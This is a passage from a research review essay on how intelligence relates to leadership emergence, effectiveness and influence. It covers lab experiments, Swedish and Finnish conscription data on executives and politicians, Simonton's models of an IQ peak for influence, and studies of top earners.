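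Experiments that change how much people speak are more convincing than statistical controls for other explanations. MacLaren mentions earlier experimental evidence that increasing a group member's speaking time raised that person's later leadership ratings. In *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues have since looked more closely at gender and suggest that men's advantage may come partly from how listeners interpret speech as well as from how much men say. They also found that variation in a person's speaking time does not have the same effect as their total speaking time.

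Who emerges as leader therefore depends partly on how much people talk, which requires no particular ability. A group that picks whoever talks most will give intelligent members only a small advantage, even if they would make better leaders. It is harder to establish whether intelligent people do make better leaders.

### Experiments that reassign managers

Most evidence on leaders' effectiveness comes from people who were already managers. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this evidence. First, companies do not assign managers to teams at random, so a manager's good results may come from having a good team. Second, managers are a selected group. Many firms promote their best salespeople, for example, so a poor seller becomes a manager only by showing some other strength. Among managers, the poor sellers may therefore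 be the better leaders, even though being good at selling does no harm.

If a company promotes people for being either very bright or very good with colleagues, its less bright managers will tend to have better people skills than its brighter ones. Intelligence will then look less useful among its managers than it would if the company picked them at random.

Weidmann and colleagues recruited 555 people, mostly students, to work in teams of three at a laboratory in Essex, England. In some sessions they chose the managers at random, and in others they gave the role to those who most wanted it. Each manager then led four different pairs of workers, assigned at random.

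The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems for eight minutes. A team's overall score was its lowest score on the three kinds of problem, so neglecting one kind lowered the overall score. The manager assigned the work and could reassign it at any time. Only the manager could see the overall score, and the manager had to ask the workers which kind of problem was holding it back.

Before the team sessions, everyone had solved similar problems alone. The researchers used these results to predict each team's score, then measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. If a manager's four teams kept beating their predictions, the manager was presumably helping them. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations.

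Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was one of only two characteristics that predicted success among managers chosen by lottery. The researchers measured it with Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Its correlation with the manager's contribution was 0.22 among managers chosen by lottery, 0.29 among those who had asked for the job, and 0.25 among all 186 managers.

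The other predictor was economic decision-making skill, measured with a game in which players match workers to the tasks that suit them. It correlated at 0.23 among the lottery managers and 0.16 for the whole group. Extraversion, which is consistently associated with leadership in other research, correlated at -0.07 among lottery managers and -0.23 among those who wanted the role.

The correlation of 0.25 is similar to the old averages but not directly comparable to them, because it is uncorrected and based on only four rounds per manager. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that lasting differences between managers made up only about a fifth of the variation in their estimated contributions, and luck the rest. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of that share, as in the correction for unreliable ratings, would raise it to more than 0.5. This estimate has a wide margin of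 error, but it suggests that intelligence could account for a substantial part of what makes one manager better than another.

Still, by the same calculation, teams whose manager scored one standard deviation above average on Raven's did only about an eighth of a standard deviation better. Managers did not change results very much, so even a high correlation between intelligence and good management would not show that intelligence gives a leader much power over results.

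The managers who asked for the job did slightly worse than those chosen by lottery, by about 0.13 standard deviations, though the difference could have been due to chance. People who wanted to manage tended to be extraverted, male, willing to take risks and more overconfident about how well they had done. Groups and companies that let people volunteer to lead may be selecting partly for confidence.

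### From the laboratory to the shop floor

To check the result outside the laboratory, the researchers looked up 73 of the managers on LinkedIn. A Raven's score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.13 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. The sample is small and the managers were early in their careers, but the pattern agrees with the experiment.

The researchers tested store managers at a large South American grocery chain and compared sales in the same stores under different managers. Economic decision-making skill again predicted success. In an analysis of 94 managers, those with one standard deviation more of this skill performed 0.19 standard deviations better. Intelligence, measured by Raven's scores, did not predict success (estimate -0.03).

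That estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with values from about -0.21 to 0.14. The managers took a shortened version of the test, and the chain had already selected them, so range restriction may have hidden a weak positive relation. The company also chose which stores its managers moved to, although it says it did so mainly to develop their skills. The result gives reason to doubt that the laboratory correlation of 0.25 carries over to long-term management, but it is too imprecise to show that intelligence makes no difference there.

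The abstract of a 2024 working paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, named both fluid intelligence and economic decision-making skill as predictors of good management. The abstract of the journal version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), mentions only economic decision-making skill.

The evidence from the shops favours an ability closely related to the work over skill with abstract patterns, but it does not separate either from general cognitive ability. It therefore does not show that mental ability is irrelevant. Players of the decision-making game must keep track of many numbers and see who has the greatest relative advantage at which task, so general cognitive ability very likely contributes to their scores too. Raven's matrices are only one test of that ability.

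### Leading people and leading AI agents

A second experiment tested how well leaders get information from other people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents built with large language models. In each puzzle, a leader and three followers had to work out, for example, why a machine had broken down. Each member held clues that nobody else had, so the leader had to learn the others' clues by talking to them, combine these with their own and decide how likely each of five answers was.

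Leaders mattered much more here than in the Essex experiment. Having a leader one standard deviation better than average improved a team's performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.55 after the researchers allowed for the leader's own problem-solving skill, intelligence and typing speed, so most of what a good leader added came from something other than these abilities. Good leaders solved 53 per cent of the problems, while poor ones, one standard deviation below average, solved only 10 per cent.

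Fluid intelligence was still among the strongest predictors of success, along with decision-making skill and emotion recognition. Emotion recognition correlated at 0.45 with success in leading humans. It had made no difference among the lottery managers in the Essex experiment, perhaps because dividing up tasks depends less on reading people than getting information from them does. Leaders need different abilities depending on what their group has to do, which is one more reason why the average correlation across all kinds of leadership will be modest.

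People who led human teams well also tended to lead teams of AI agents well. Their scores with the two kinds of team correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for unreliability. The study mainly aimed to find a cheaper way to test leadership, and it gives no evidence of how well AI agents would lead people. The researchers had also not yet linked the scores to success in real jobs.

Talking a lot helps a person become the leader of a group, as the babble hypothesis predicts, but in this experiment the number of words a leader used had no connection with how well the team did. Successful leaders asked more questions, said "we" and "us" more often, and had teams whose members took more turns in the conversation.

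## How intelligent chief executives and politicians are

Chief executives and members of parliament have far more power than the leaders in those experiments, who led a few people for a few minutes. Researchers can rarely give them intelligence tests, so they have usually estimated their ability from their education or earlier income. Those are poor measures, because a rich family can help a child of average ability get into a good university and a well-paid job. Sweden has better evidence, because its army tested almost every young man for decades and kept the results.

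### The Swedish conscription records

Military service was compulsory for Swedish men until 2010. The army summoned nearly all of them at about 18, according to *The Swedish military conscription register*, a guide to the records. *Systemic inflammation measured by erythrocyte sedimentation rate and cognitive function*, which uses those records, reports a conscription rate of about 98 per cent before 1995. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) reports about 90 per cent for men born between 1951 and 1980.

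The examination took two days. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial problems such as folding metal shapes, and technical understanding. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the Nordic armies wanted these tests to measure ability independently of schooling. Conscripts had good reason to try hard because better results led to better placements.

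A psychologist then interviewed each man and rated his sense of responsibility, independence, sociability, persistence and emotional stability. Economists call this rating non-cognitive ability, or the leadership score. The army reported both scores on a scale from 1 to 9. Roughly the middle fifth of men score 5, and the top 4 per cent score 9. One point is half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points.

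The men who ran large companies took the test, on average, about thirty years before they held those jobs, so their success cannot have raised their scores. Their job titles could not have influenced the examiner either, though a title might influence someone rating a leader's intelligence in a group. Range restriction is also a minor problem because the army tested almost everyone.

The records cover only men, however, and family background can affect a score at 18. The leadership score probably also reflects some cognitive ability. It correlates with the cognitive score at 0.34, and according to Dal Bó and colleagues, the psychologist saw the written test result before the interview, and only men who scored at least 5 on the test had the full leadership evaluation.

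### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had run a company with at least five employees, and 148 had run a large one, with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars).

The median large-company chief executive scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He also scored higher than 92 per cent of men in non-cognitive ability and was taller than 74 per cent. In companies with assets below 100 million kronor, the median chief executive scored higher than only 66 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 106.

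Adams and colleagues also combined the three traits into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Non-cognitive ability received 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. On these weights, a centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on the combined score. He was in the top 9 per cent when the researchers left out cognitive ability and weighted the other two traits equally, and in the top 14 per cent when they left out non-cognitive ability instead.

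Chief executives of large companies averaged 7.2 in cognitive ability, slightly below doctors at 7.5 and about level with engineers at 7.1. The chief executives stood out more in non-cognitive ability, averaging 7.4 compared with 6.4 for doctors and 5.9 for engineers.

Among chief executives of all companies, pay rose steadily with each trait. Among men with the same non-cognitive ability and height, those with a cognitive score one standard deviation higher were paid about 13 per cent more, partly because cleverer men ran bigger companies, which pay more. Adams and colleagues also tested whether very high intelligence might be a handicap by splitting the men who scored 9 into four groups, each about 1 per cent of the population. Pay rose almost linearly with cognitive score except at the lowest scores, although a study of Swedish wages in general reports a plateau near the top.

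Still, the three traits explain little of the difference in pay. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9 per cent of men. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the traits.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. A cognitive ability score of at least 5 does appear nearly necessary at large companies, where only one of the 148 men scored lower, but not at small companies, where about one chief executive in six did. The apparent minimum at large companies may partly reflect a demand for degrees, which about 86 per cent of their chief executives had, compared with 26 per cent of all men.

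### Many able men and few posts

At the rate in the Swedish data, about 117 in every million men run a large company, and about half of those are in the top 5 per cent on the combined score. Men in the top 5 per cent are therefore about 19 times as likely as other men to run a large company. Their chance is still only about 1 in 860, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for other men.

The same calculation for cognitive ability alone uses the published distribution of scores. The IQ bands are approximate.

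| Cognitive score | Rough IQ | Men in the data | Large-company chief executives | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | below 96 | 446,000 | 1 | 1 in 446,000 |
| 5 | 96 to 104 | 283,000 | 11 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 6 | 104 to 111 | 219,000 | 34 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 7 | 111 to 119 | 165,000 | 45 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 8 | 119 to 126 | 100,000 | 32 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 9 | above 126 | 53,000 | 25 | 1 in 2,100 |

In the table, men who scored 9 were 12 times as likely to run a large company as men who scored 5, which supports the view that selection for power depends heavily on intelligence. More than 2,000 men who scored 9 did not run a large company for each one who did, but this low rate is weak evidence about how much intelligence matters, because there were only 148 posts and 53,000 men with that score. Even if those men had filled every post, only about 1 in 360 of them would have run a large company.

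The men appointed as chief executives had a median IQ of 114. If companies had appointed the 148 men with the highest cognitive ability, all of them would have had IQs above about 155, so other things must have mattered a great deal.

A rough calculation converts this into a correlation. It assumes that every man has some overall fitness for running a large company, made up of ability, contacts, ambition, luck and anything else that counts, that this fitness follows a bell curve, and that the 148 fittest men get the posts. Those men would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in fitness, but their cognitive scores averaged only 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing 1.04 by 3.9 gives a correlation of about 0.27 between cognitive ability and overall fitness, the same as the corrected figure in *Intelligence and leadership*. The exact match is a coincidence, since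 the two figures measure different things, but it is reassuring that data on a whole population of men give a result in the same range as many small studies of groups.

By the same method, the correlation is about 0.33 for non-cognitive ability and about 0.17 for height. Being a chief executive in Sweden therefore correlates more with intelligence than with height. Patel suspected the opposite about extreme power, though he may have had heads of government in mind.

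### Politicians

Swedish men who enter politics score above average in cognitive ability, and those in higher offices score higher still. Dal Bó and colleagues studied candidates and office-holders at elections between 1991 and 2010. The average man scored 5.1, while men who stood for a local council and lost averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament would have an IQ of about 113, almost the same as the median large-company chief executive. Leadership scores rose in the same order, from 5.3 for the average man to 6.8 for members of parliament. Economic theory gives some reason to expect politicians to be less able than average, because able people earn more elsewhere and so give up more income by entering politics.

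The next table compares politicians with men in other jobs in 2011, when politicians' scores were slightly lower than over the whole period.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
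| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings, who mostly grew up in the same home, to test whether scores rise with rank only because rich families produce both high scorers and politicians. The gap in cognitive ability between councillors and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and the whole population. Something that siblings share, whether upbringing or genes, accounts for the remaining 30 per cent. Councillors' fathers also came almost evenly from all income levels, while the fathers of doctors and chief executives were more often rich.

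Swedish voters mostly choose between parties, and the parties decide the order in which their candidates win seats. On average, the candidate at the top of a party's list scored higher than those below. The Swedish results therefore show much more about which of their colleagues party members promote than about whom voters find convincing.

Voters have more control in Finland, where parties usually list candidates alphabetically and each voter must choose one person. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, used the Finnish army's tests and found the same pattern, with candidates scoring higher than the population and winning candidates scoring higher still. Voters may have recognised ability, or able candidates may have run better campaigns. When the researchers accounted for all the traits together, arithmetic reasoning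 predicted winning better than verbal reasoning did, which one would not expect if clever candidates won mainly because they were good with words.

### Whether able people want the posts

Some very able people would rather be doctors or professors than run a company, which would lower the average ability of chief executives even if intelligence greatly helped people get the job. In an interview for Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, Knüpfer suggested that many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money.

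The paper he co-wrote gives less support to preference as the main explanation. Adams and colleagues looked at men whose combined score for cognitive ability, personality and height was higher than that of the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them worked in company management, more than 100 for every large-company chief executive, and 3,610 of them already ran smaller companies. Science Norway reported this as more than a hundred cleverer employees for every chief executive of a large company, but the comparison covers managers in all companies and isn't based on cognitive ability alone. Preference could be the main explanation only if most of these managers did not want a top job, even though they had already chosen the career that leads to one.

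Preference probably explains more about why men who never went into management did not become chief executives. Two thirds of the men with high combined scores worked outside management, some in engineering, teaching or medicine. The figures cannot show how many of them could have become chief executives if they had tried. The correlation of 0.27 therefore applies to reaching the top when people choose their own careers, and intelligence might help more among people who all want the same post.

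In politics, by contrast, preference seems to draw able people in. Most Swedish councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for meetings, yet they are more able than average. Dal Bó and colleagues found this even in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, and concluded that many able people must enter politics because they care about it.

### Office and influence over people

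High office is an imperfect measure of influence because much of a chief executive's authority comes with the job, and because some influential people, such as writers and advisers, hold no office.

Chief executives' cognitive ability also varies with how they got the job. Men who founded a family company and still ran it averaged 5.8, against 6.3 for chief executives of companies outside family control. Family companies are smaller, which explains part of the gap, but a gap remains among companies of similar size. Founders have no board to appoint them and must win over customers, lenders and staff, and intelligence may matter less for that than for winning promotion.

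More powerful politicians do not always have higher scores. Dal Bó and colleagues write that people commonly see the mayor of a large or medium-sized municipality as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, but mayors had lower average scores than members of parliament. This suggests that a more competitive national selection process may be more demanding than a local one, regardless of how much power the winner receives.

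There is little evidence that more intelligent chief executives and politicians have more effect once in office. Adams and colleagues studied about 1,700 chief executives who had moved between companies and found that three traits, including cognitive ability, explained hardly any of the differences in how they managed debt, investment or acquisitions. In Finland, Jokela and colleagues used very close elections, where chance largely decides who wins, to test whether electing abler councillors improved a municipality's finances. Councillors with strong leadership motivation did improve them. The estimates for cognitive ability also pointed towards better finances, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

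## Whether the advantage shrinks or reverses at high IQ

The average correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership does not show whether ten extra IQ points help a person with an IQ of 140 as much as a person with an IQ of 100. Writers have given several different answers. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought that IQ differences matter less at higher levels, so that 30 points mean more between 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160. Malcolm Gladwell wrote in his book *Outliers* (2008) that beyond about 120, more IQ seems to bring no measurable advantage in the real world. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that too much intelligence can reduce a leader's influence.

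Only Simonton's idea gives a reason to expect a much more intelligent being to have less influence than a clever human. If Jensen is right, each increase in intelligence still adds some influence.

### Simonton's four models

Simonton assumed that intelligence follows a bell curve and worked out what share of a group one person could influence. He built four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) restates all four on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16.

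In the intellectual superiority model, people accept influence from anyone who solves problems better than they do. A leader's influence is therefore the share of people with lower IQs, which is 50 per cent at an IQ of 100, 84 per cent at 116 and 98 per cent at 132. The first 16-point increase adds 34 percentage points and the second adds only 14. In this model, the gains from higher IQ shrink, as Jensen said, but influence never falls.

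In the comprehension model, people must also understand the leader. According to Antonakis and colleagues, a leader much more intelligent than the group may offer solutions that are hard to follow, speak in a complicated way, and seem too cerebral to be one of its members. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to one standard deviation above them, so a leader can influence only those between their own level and one standard deviation below it. That band holds the most people, 38 per cent, when it is centred on the average, which puts the best IQ for a leader at 108.

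The criticism model adds rivals. People more intelligent than the leader can find fault with what the leader says, so Simonton subtracted their share from the share who follow. If z is the leader's distance above the average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of people below that point, then

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

Suppose the leader becomes slightly more intelligent. The people the leader overtakes stop being critics and become followers, so they count twice. Meanwhile, some people at the bottom of the band stop understanding. If φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, the gain is 2φ(z) and the loss is φ(z − 1), and influence peaks where the two are equal. The ratio of φ(z − 1) to φ(z) is e<sup>z − 1/2</sup>, and setting this to 2 gives

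z = ln 2 + 1/2 ≈ 1.19,

or an IQ of 119. The table shows influence at several levels, with a last column for a leader whom everyone less intelligent can follow.

| z | IQ | Can follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Influence | Influence if everyone below can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 108 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4% | 38.3% |
| 1.19 | 119 | 30.7% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 76.7% |
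| 2 | 132 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 148 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 99.7% |

A leader with an IQ of 148 has almost no critics, but hardly anyone understands them either.

The intellectual stratification model accounts for differences in average intelligence between groups, from juvenile gangs to national parliaments. The best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average, so in a group that averages 110 it is about 129. Simonton therefore claimed that leaders do best about 1.2 standard deviations above the people they lead, not that an IQ above 120 is a handicap everywhere. The best gap should be smaller where a leader's main job is to keep people happy and larger where it is to solve problems.

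Every model with a peak assumes that leaders do not simplify their message. Simonton reasoned that simple language might sound condescending to less intelligent people and unsophisticated to everyone else. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader could simplify without putting off either group, comprehension would stop mattering. Influence in the criticism model would then be 2Φ(z) − 1, which rises at every value of z, as the last column shows. Good teachers and politicians constantly simplify without losing their colleagues' respect, so the assumption is doubtful in general. It is even more doubtful for a speaker, human or machine, who can adapt the message to each listener.

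The location of the peak depends little on the assumption that people can follow someone at most one standard deviation above them. If the limit were d standard deviations, the same derivation would put the peak at z = (ln 2)/d + d/2, which is 1.21 for a limit of 1.5 and 1.35 for a limit of 2. The limit has a much larger effect on influence past the peak. With a limit of 2, a leader with an IQ of 148 would keep an influence of about 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a limit of 1. A study that found a peak near 120 would therefore be weak evidence of how badly a far more intelligent leader would do.

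### A test on managers

Antonakis and colleagues were the first to test the theory directly. They studied 379 middle managers from 30 countries, most of them employed by seven multinational companies. Only 171 have IQ scores, because testing was impractical on half of the occasions when the researchers collected data. These 171 took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general cognitive ability, under supervision, and their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111.

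Each company's human resources department, rather than the manager, chose who would rate the manager. On average, nearly eight people rated each manager anonymously. Most were subordinates, but colleagues and the manager's own boss also took part. They reported how often the manager did various things, and the researchers grouped these behaviors into 13 leadership styles. Ten of the styles count as effective, such as inspiring people, planning strategy and helping staff past obstacles. The others include stepping in only after something has gone wrong and avoiding decisions.

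The researchers predicted in advance that ratings would peak at a manager IQ of 124. They assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, typical of office staff, and added 18 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. In the data, ratings for the effective styles rose with managers' IQ, peaked at about 120 and then fell.

To find the peak, the researchers fitted a curve using both IQ and its square. The squared term, which lets the line bend, was statistically significant for eight of the ten effective styles, though one of the eight met only the lenient 10 per cent threshold. The slope at a given IQ is the change in ratings, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in IQ. It was 0.55 at an IQ of 106, 0.33 at 111, -0.37 at 124 and -0.61 at 128. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives -0.37 for an IQ of 128, but the table of slopes and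 the underlying coefficients both give -0.61.

Once the researchers had accounted for personality, age and gender, a straight-line effect of intelligence explained only another 0.5 per cent of the variance in ratings of managers. Adding a squared term explained a further 3.4 per cent. Testing only for a straight line would have suggested that intelligence barely affects how people see their managers, but even with the curve, it explains only a few per cent of the differences in ratings. Including intelligence also improved predictions for managers left out when fitting the curve, reducing the average error from 0.370 to 0.333.

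The theory also implied that very intelligent managers would score high on the harmful styles, but the researchers found no such pattern. In *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2017) concludes that the brightest managers were struggling to use good habits rather than falling into bad ones.

All of these outcomes are other people's opinions. The researchers also asked how effective each manager was and how satisfying to work with, and these ratings again peaked at an IQ of about 119, but they had no measure of the managers' results. They warn that a very intelligent leader might do well by objective standards and still seem ineffective. That would agree with the earlier meta-analysis, in which intelligence correlated more strongly with groups' measured results than with ratings, though that difference may be due to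 chance.

The observed peak of 120 did not differ significantly from the predicted 124. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated the subordinates' average IQ, or that these managers spent more effort on relationships than on tasks. The second explanation fits their finding that agreeable managers got clearly better ratings. Another possibility is that the subordinates' IQs varied less than the whole population's, as is probably true of people in similar jobs. If their standard deviation were 12 points, and they could still follow someone 15 points above them, the formula above would put the peak about 14 points above their average, at 120. Small changes of this kind would let the theory fit any peak from about 114 to 125, so a peak at 120 is weaker support for it than it seems.

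### How a peak can appear where there is none

If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 had IQs above the point where ratings peaked, and only about 10 were above 128. The steep decline at 128 therefore comes mostly from the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to everyone. That curve was a parabola, which always has a turning point. If ratings really rose quickly at low IQs and then levelled off, the best-fitting parabola could still peak within the data and then fall.

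In 2018 the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn showed that testing for a reversal with a squared term can easily find one that does not exist, and he proposed a stricter test. The researcher fits a separate straight line to the data on each side of a break point. The data support an inverted U only if the first line rises and the second falls, each by more than chance would explain. Antonakis and colleagues ran many other checks, such as removing unusual managers and giving more weight to those with more raters, but they kept the squared term in all of them. A two-line test would have had only about 38 managers past the peak, so it might have missed a real decline.

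The way companies choose managers can also mislead researchers, which is why Weidmann and colleagues chose some of theirs by lottery. In 1946 Joseph Berkson showed that two unrelated diseases can seem connected among hospital patients, because either one can put a person in hospital. This effect, now called Berkson's paradox, can also occur among managers. Suppose intelligence and people skills are unrelated in the population, and a company promotes anyone whose scores on the two, in standard deviations above average, add up to more than 2. An employee with an IQ of 100 then needs people skills more than 2 standard deviations above average, while one with an IQ of 130 only needs to be above average. Among the managers, people skills would average 2.4 standard deviations above the population mean at an IQ of 100, 1.5 at 115 and 0.8 at 130.

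Critics of the study have raised this objection, but in its simplest form it doesn't fit the results. In the example, people skills fall fastest among managers of ordinary intelligence and more slowly among the most intelligent. Antonakis and colleagues found that ratings rose with intelligence at first and fell only at the highest levels.

A different promotion rule could produce their result. If a company promotes people who are outstanding either as experts or at working with staff, ratings will drop at the level of intelligence where expertise alone is enough for promotion. None of the companies reported using IQ scores to select managers, but promoting people for expertise would select for intelligence indirectly.

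A questionnaire can also produce a misleading curve. PsyPost's *Standard mental health tests may be inaccurate for highly intelligent people* describes a study that found a U-shaped relation between intelligence and mental health. The researchers then decided they could not rely on the curve because the questionnaires worked differently for highly intelligent people than for others. For example, the tests might count intense concentration as a symptom. Ratings of leaders could have a similar fault if people judge the same behaviour differently in a boss they consider brilliant.

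### Studies that follow people from youth

Researchers can avoid selection problems by testing people when they are young and following all of them, whatever they go on to do. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) did this with 48,558 people from four long-running studies, three in the United States and one in Britain, the oldest of which began in 1957. They compared ability measured in youth with education, income, health, well-being and social life in adulthood.

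Higher ability was associated with better results on most of these outcomes, explaining between 0.2 and 26 per cent of the variance, depending on the outcome. The relationship was usually either linear and moderate to strong, or close to zero, and nearly all the curvature was too small to matter in practice. Brown and colleagues found no IQ threshold, whether at 100 or 120, above which more ability stopped helping or did harm.

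This is much better evidence than a sample of 171 managers about what happens around an IQ of 120, because about 4,400 of the participants would score above that level on a bell curve. Only about 65 would score above 145, so the study provides much less evidence about extremely intelligent people. It also did not measure people's influence over others, which is all that Simonton's theory is about. Someone could have a high income and a good social life without leading or persuading anyone. The findings therefore count strongly against Gladwell's general claim but only indirectly against Simonton's theory.

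Studies of ordinary jobs also rarely find a bend in the relation between ability and performance. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a study of adults' finances, cites a review in which only 5 to 6 per cent of studies of ability and job performance found a curved relation. Chance alone would produce about that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Small studies often miss real curves, as Antonakis and colleagues point out, so this does not rule out a bend at the top.

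The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers the high-ability range that ordinary samples miss. Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, recruiting children who, by about the age of 13, did as well on a university admission test as people several years older. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later led the study and followed the participants for decades. Even within the top 1 per cent of ability, the top quarter earned more doctorates and produced more patents and scientific publications than the bottom quarter.

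The top 1 per cent starts at an IQ of about 135, roughly where Chollet expected extra ability to stop adding impact. In scientific achievement, extra ability clearly keeps adding impact beyond that point. But patents and publications depend mostly on having good ideas, and the participants had little need to persuade people much less able than themselves. Their careers do not show whether the same ability would have helped them lead a sales team or win an election.

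### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used Swedish conscription records to test whether the best-paid men are the most intelligent. They compared each man's test result at 18 or 19 with his earnings over 11 years around the age of 40. The sample was 59,387 Swedish-born men, according to the paper's account of its data, quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

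Average ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year and then stopped rising. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar. Linköping University (2023) reported in its statement on the study that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their cognitive ability. Swedish members of parliament score lower on average than doctors, as the earlier comparison of occupations showed.

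Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of men at each wage, not the average wage of men at each level of ability, and the two can follow different patterns. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains why, using a mathematical model that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. In the model, simulated people with different levels of skill make repeated attempts at something, and each success makes the next one more likely. More skilled people still succeed more often on average. But moderately skilled people are far more common, and the luckiest of them succeed early and keep building on that success. These lucky people outnumber the highly skilled at the very top, so the most successful group can be less skilled on average than the group just below it.

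Such a plateau could therefore appear even if extra intelligence raised people's expected pay at every level. The pay of Swedish chief executives kept rising with cognitive score even among the top scorers, which suggests that this is possible. The plateau would then be evidence that luck and family advantages matter a great deal for reaching the top, not that a high IQ is of no use there.

The plateau did not appear in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a short and preliminary paper, repeated the analysis with 336,000 men who had taken the Finnish army's tests. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked almost identical below the top tenth of earners, but above that point the Finnish curve became steeper. The average man in the top 1 per cent of earners was at the 80th percentile of cognitive ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of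 earnings. Those men were only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th percentile of earnings.

Terviö also calculated average earnings at each level of ability. Earnings rose across the whole range, slightly faster near the top. This steepening is unlikely to be an artifact of the data, because the Finnish records replace the highest wages with a lower typical figure, which would tend to flatten the curve at the top. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the abstract of a later study of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, which found the same upward bend in both countries. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost no top earners had the lowest scores.

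Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. He considered whether the countries distinguish wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, and whether future top earners in Sweden had made less effort on the test. Persistent Ruminator's newsletter article *IQ & Income* notes that in the Swedish data the link between ability and wages grows stronger as careers progress. The graphs do not clearly show that any plateau remains after 20 years of work.

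On balance, this evidence suggests that earnings do not generally plateau at high IQ, and even the Swedish data show no large penalty. But pay is only a rough measure of influence, since a surgeon may earn more than a mayor but have less influence over people.

### American presidents

Presidents need to win people over and then use the power they gain, so they can be used to compare the two abilities. Antonakis and colleagues reanalysed Simonton's data on 41 presidents and found a correlation of 0.55 between estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of performance. Assuming both measures had a reliability of 0.80, they corrected this to 0.69, far above the usual figures for leaders. They suggest that the correlation is so high because the United States does not select its presidents for intelligence, so presidents differ widely in it.

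The same paper reports a different pattern for popularity with voters, with the brightest presidents winning by the narrowest margins. It also quotes Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". If both findings hold, very high intelligence made presidents better at the job but less appealing to the public, which is close to what Simonton's theory predicts about leaders and the groups they lead.

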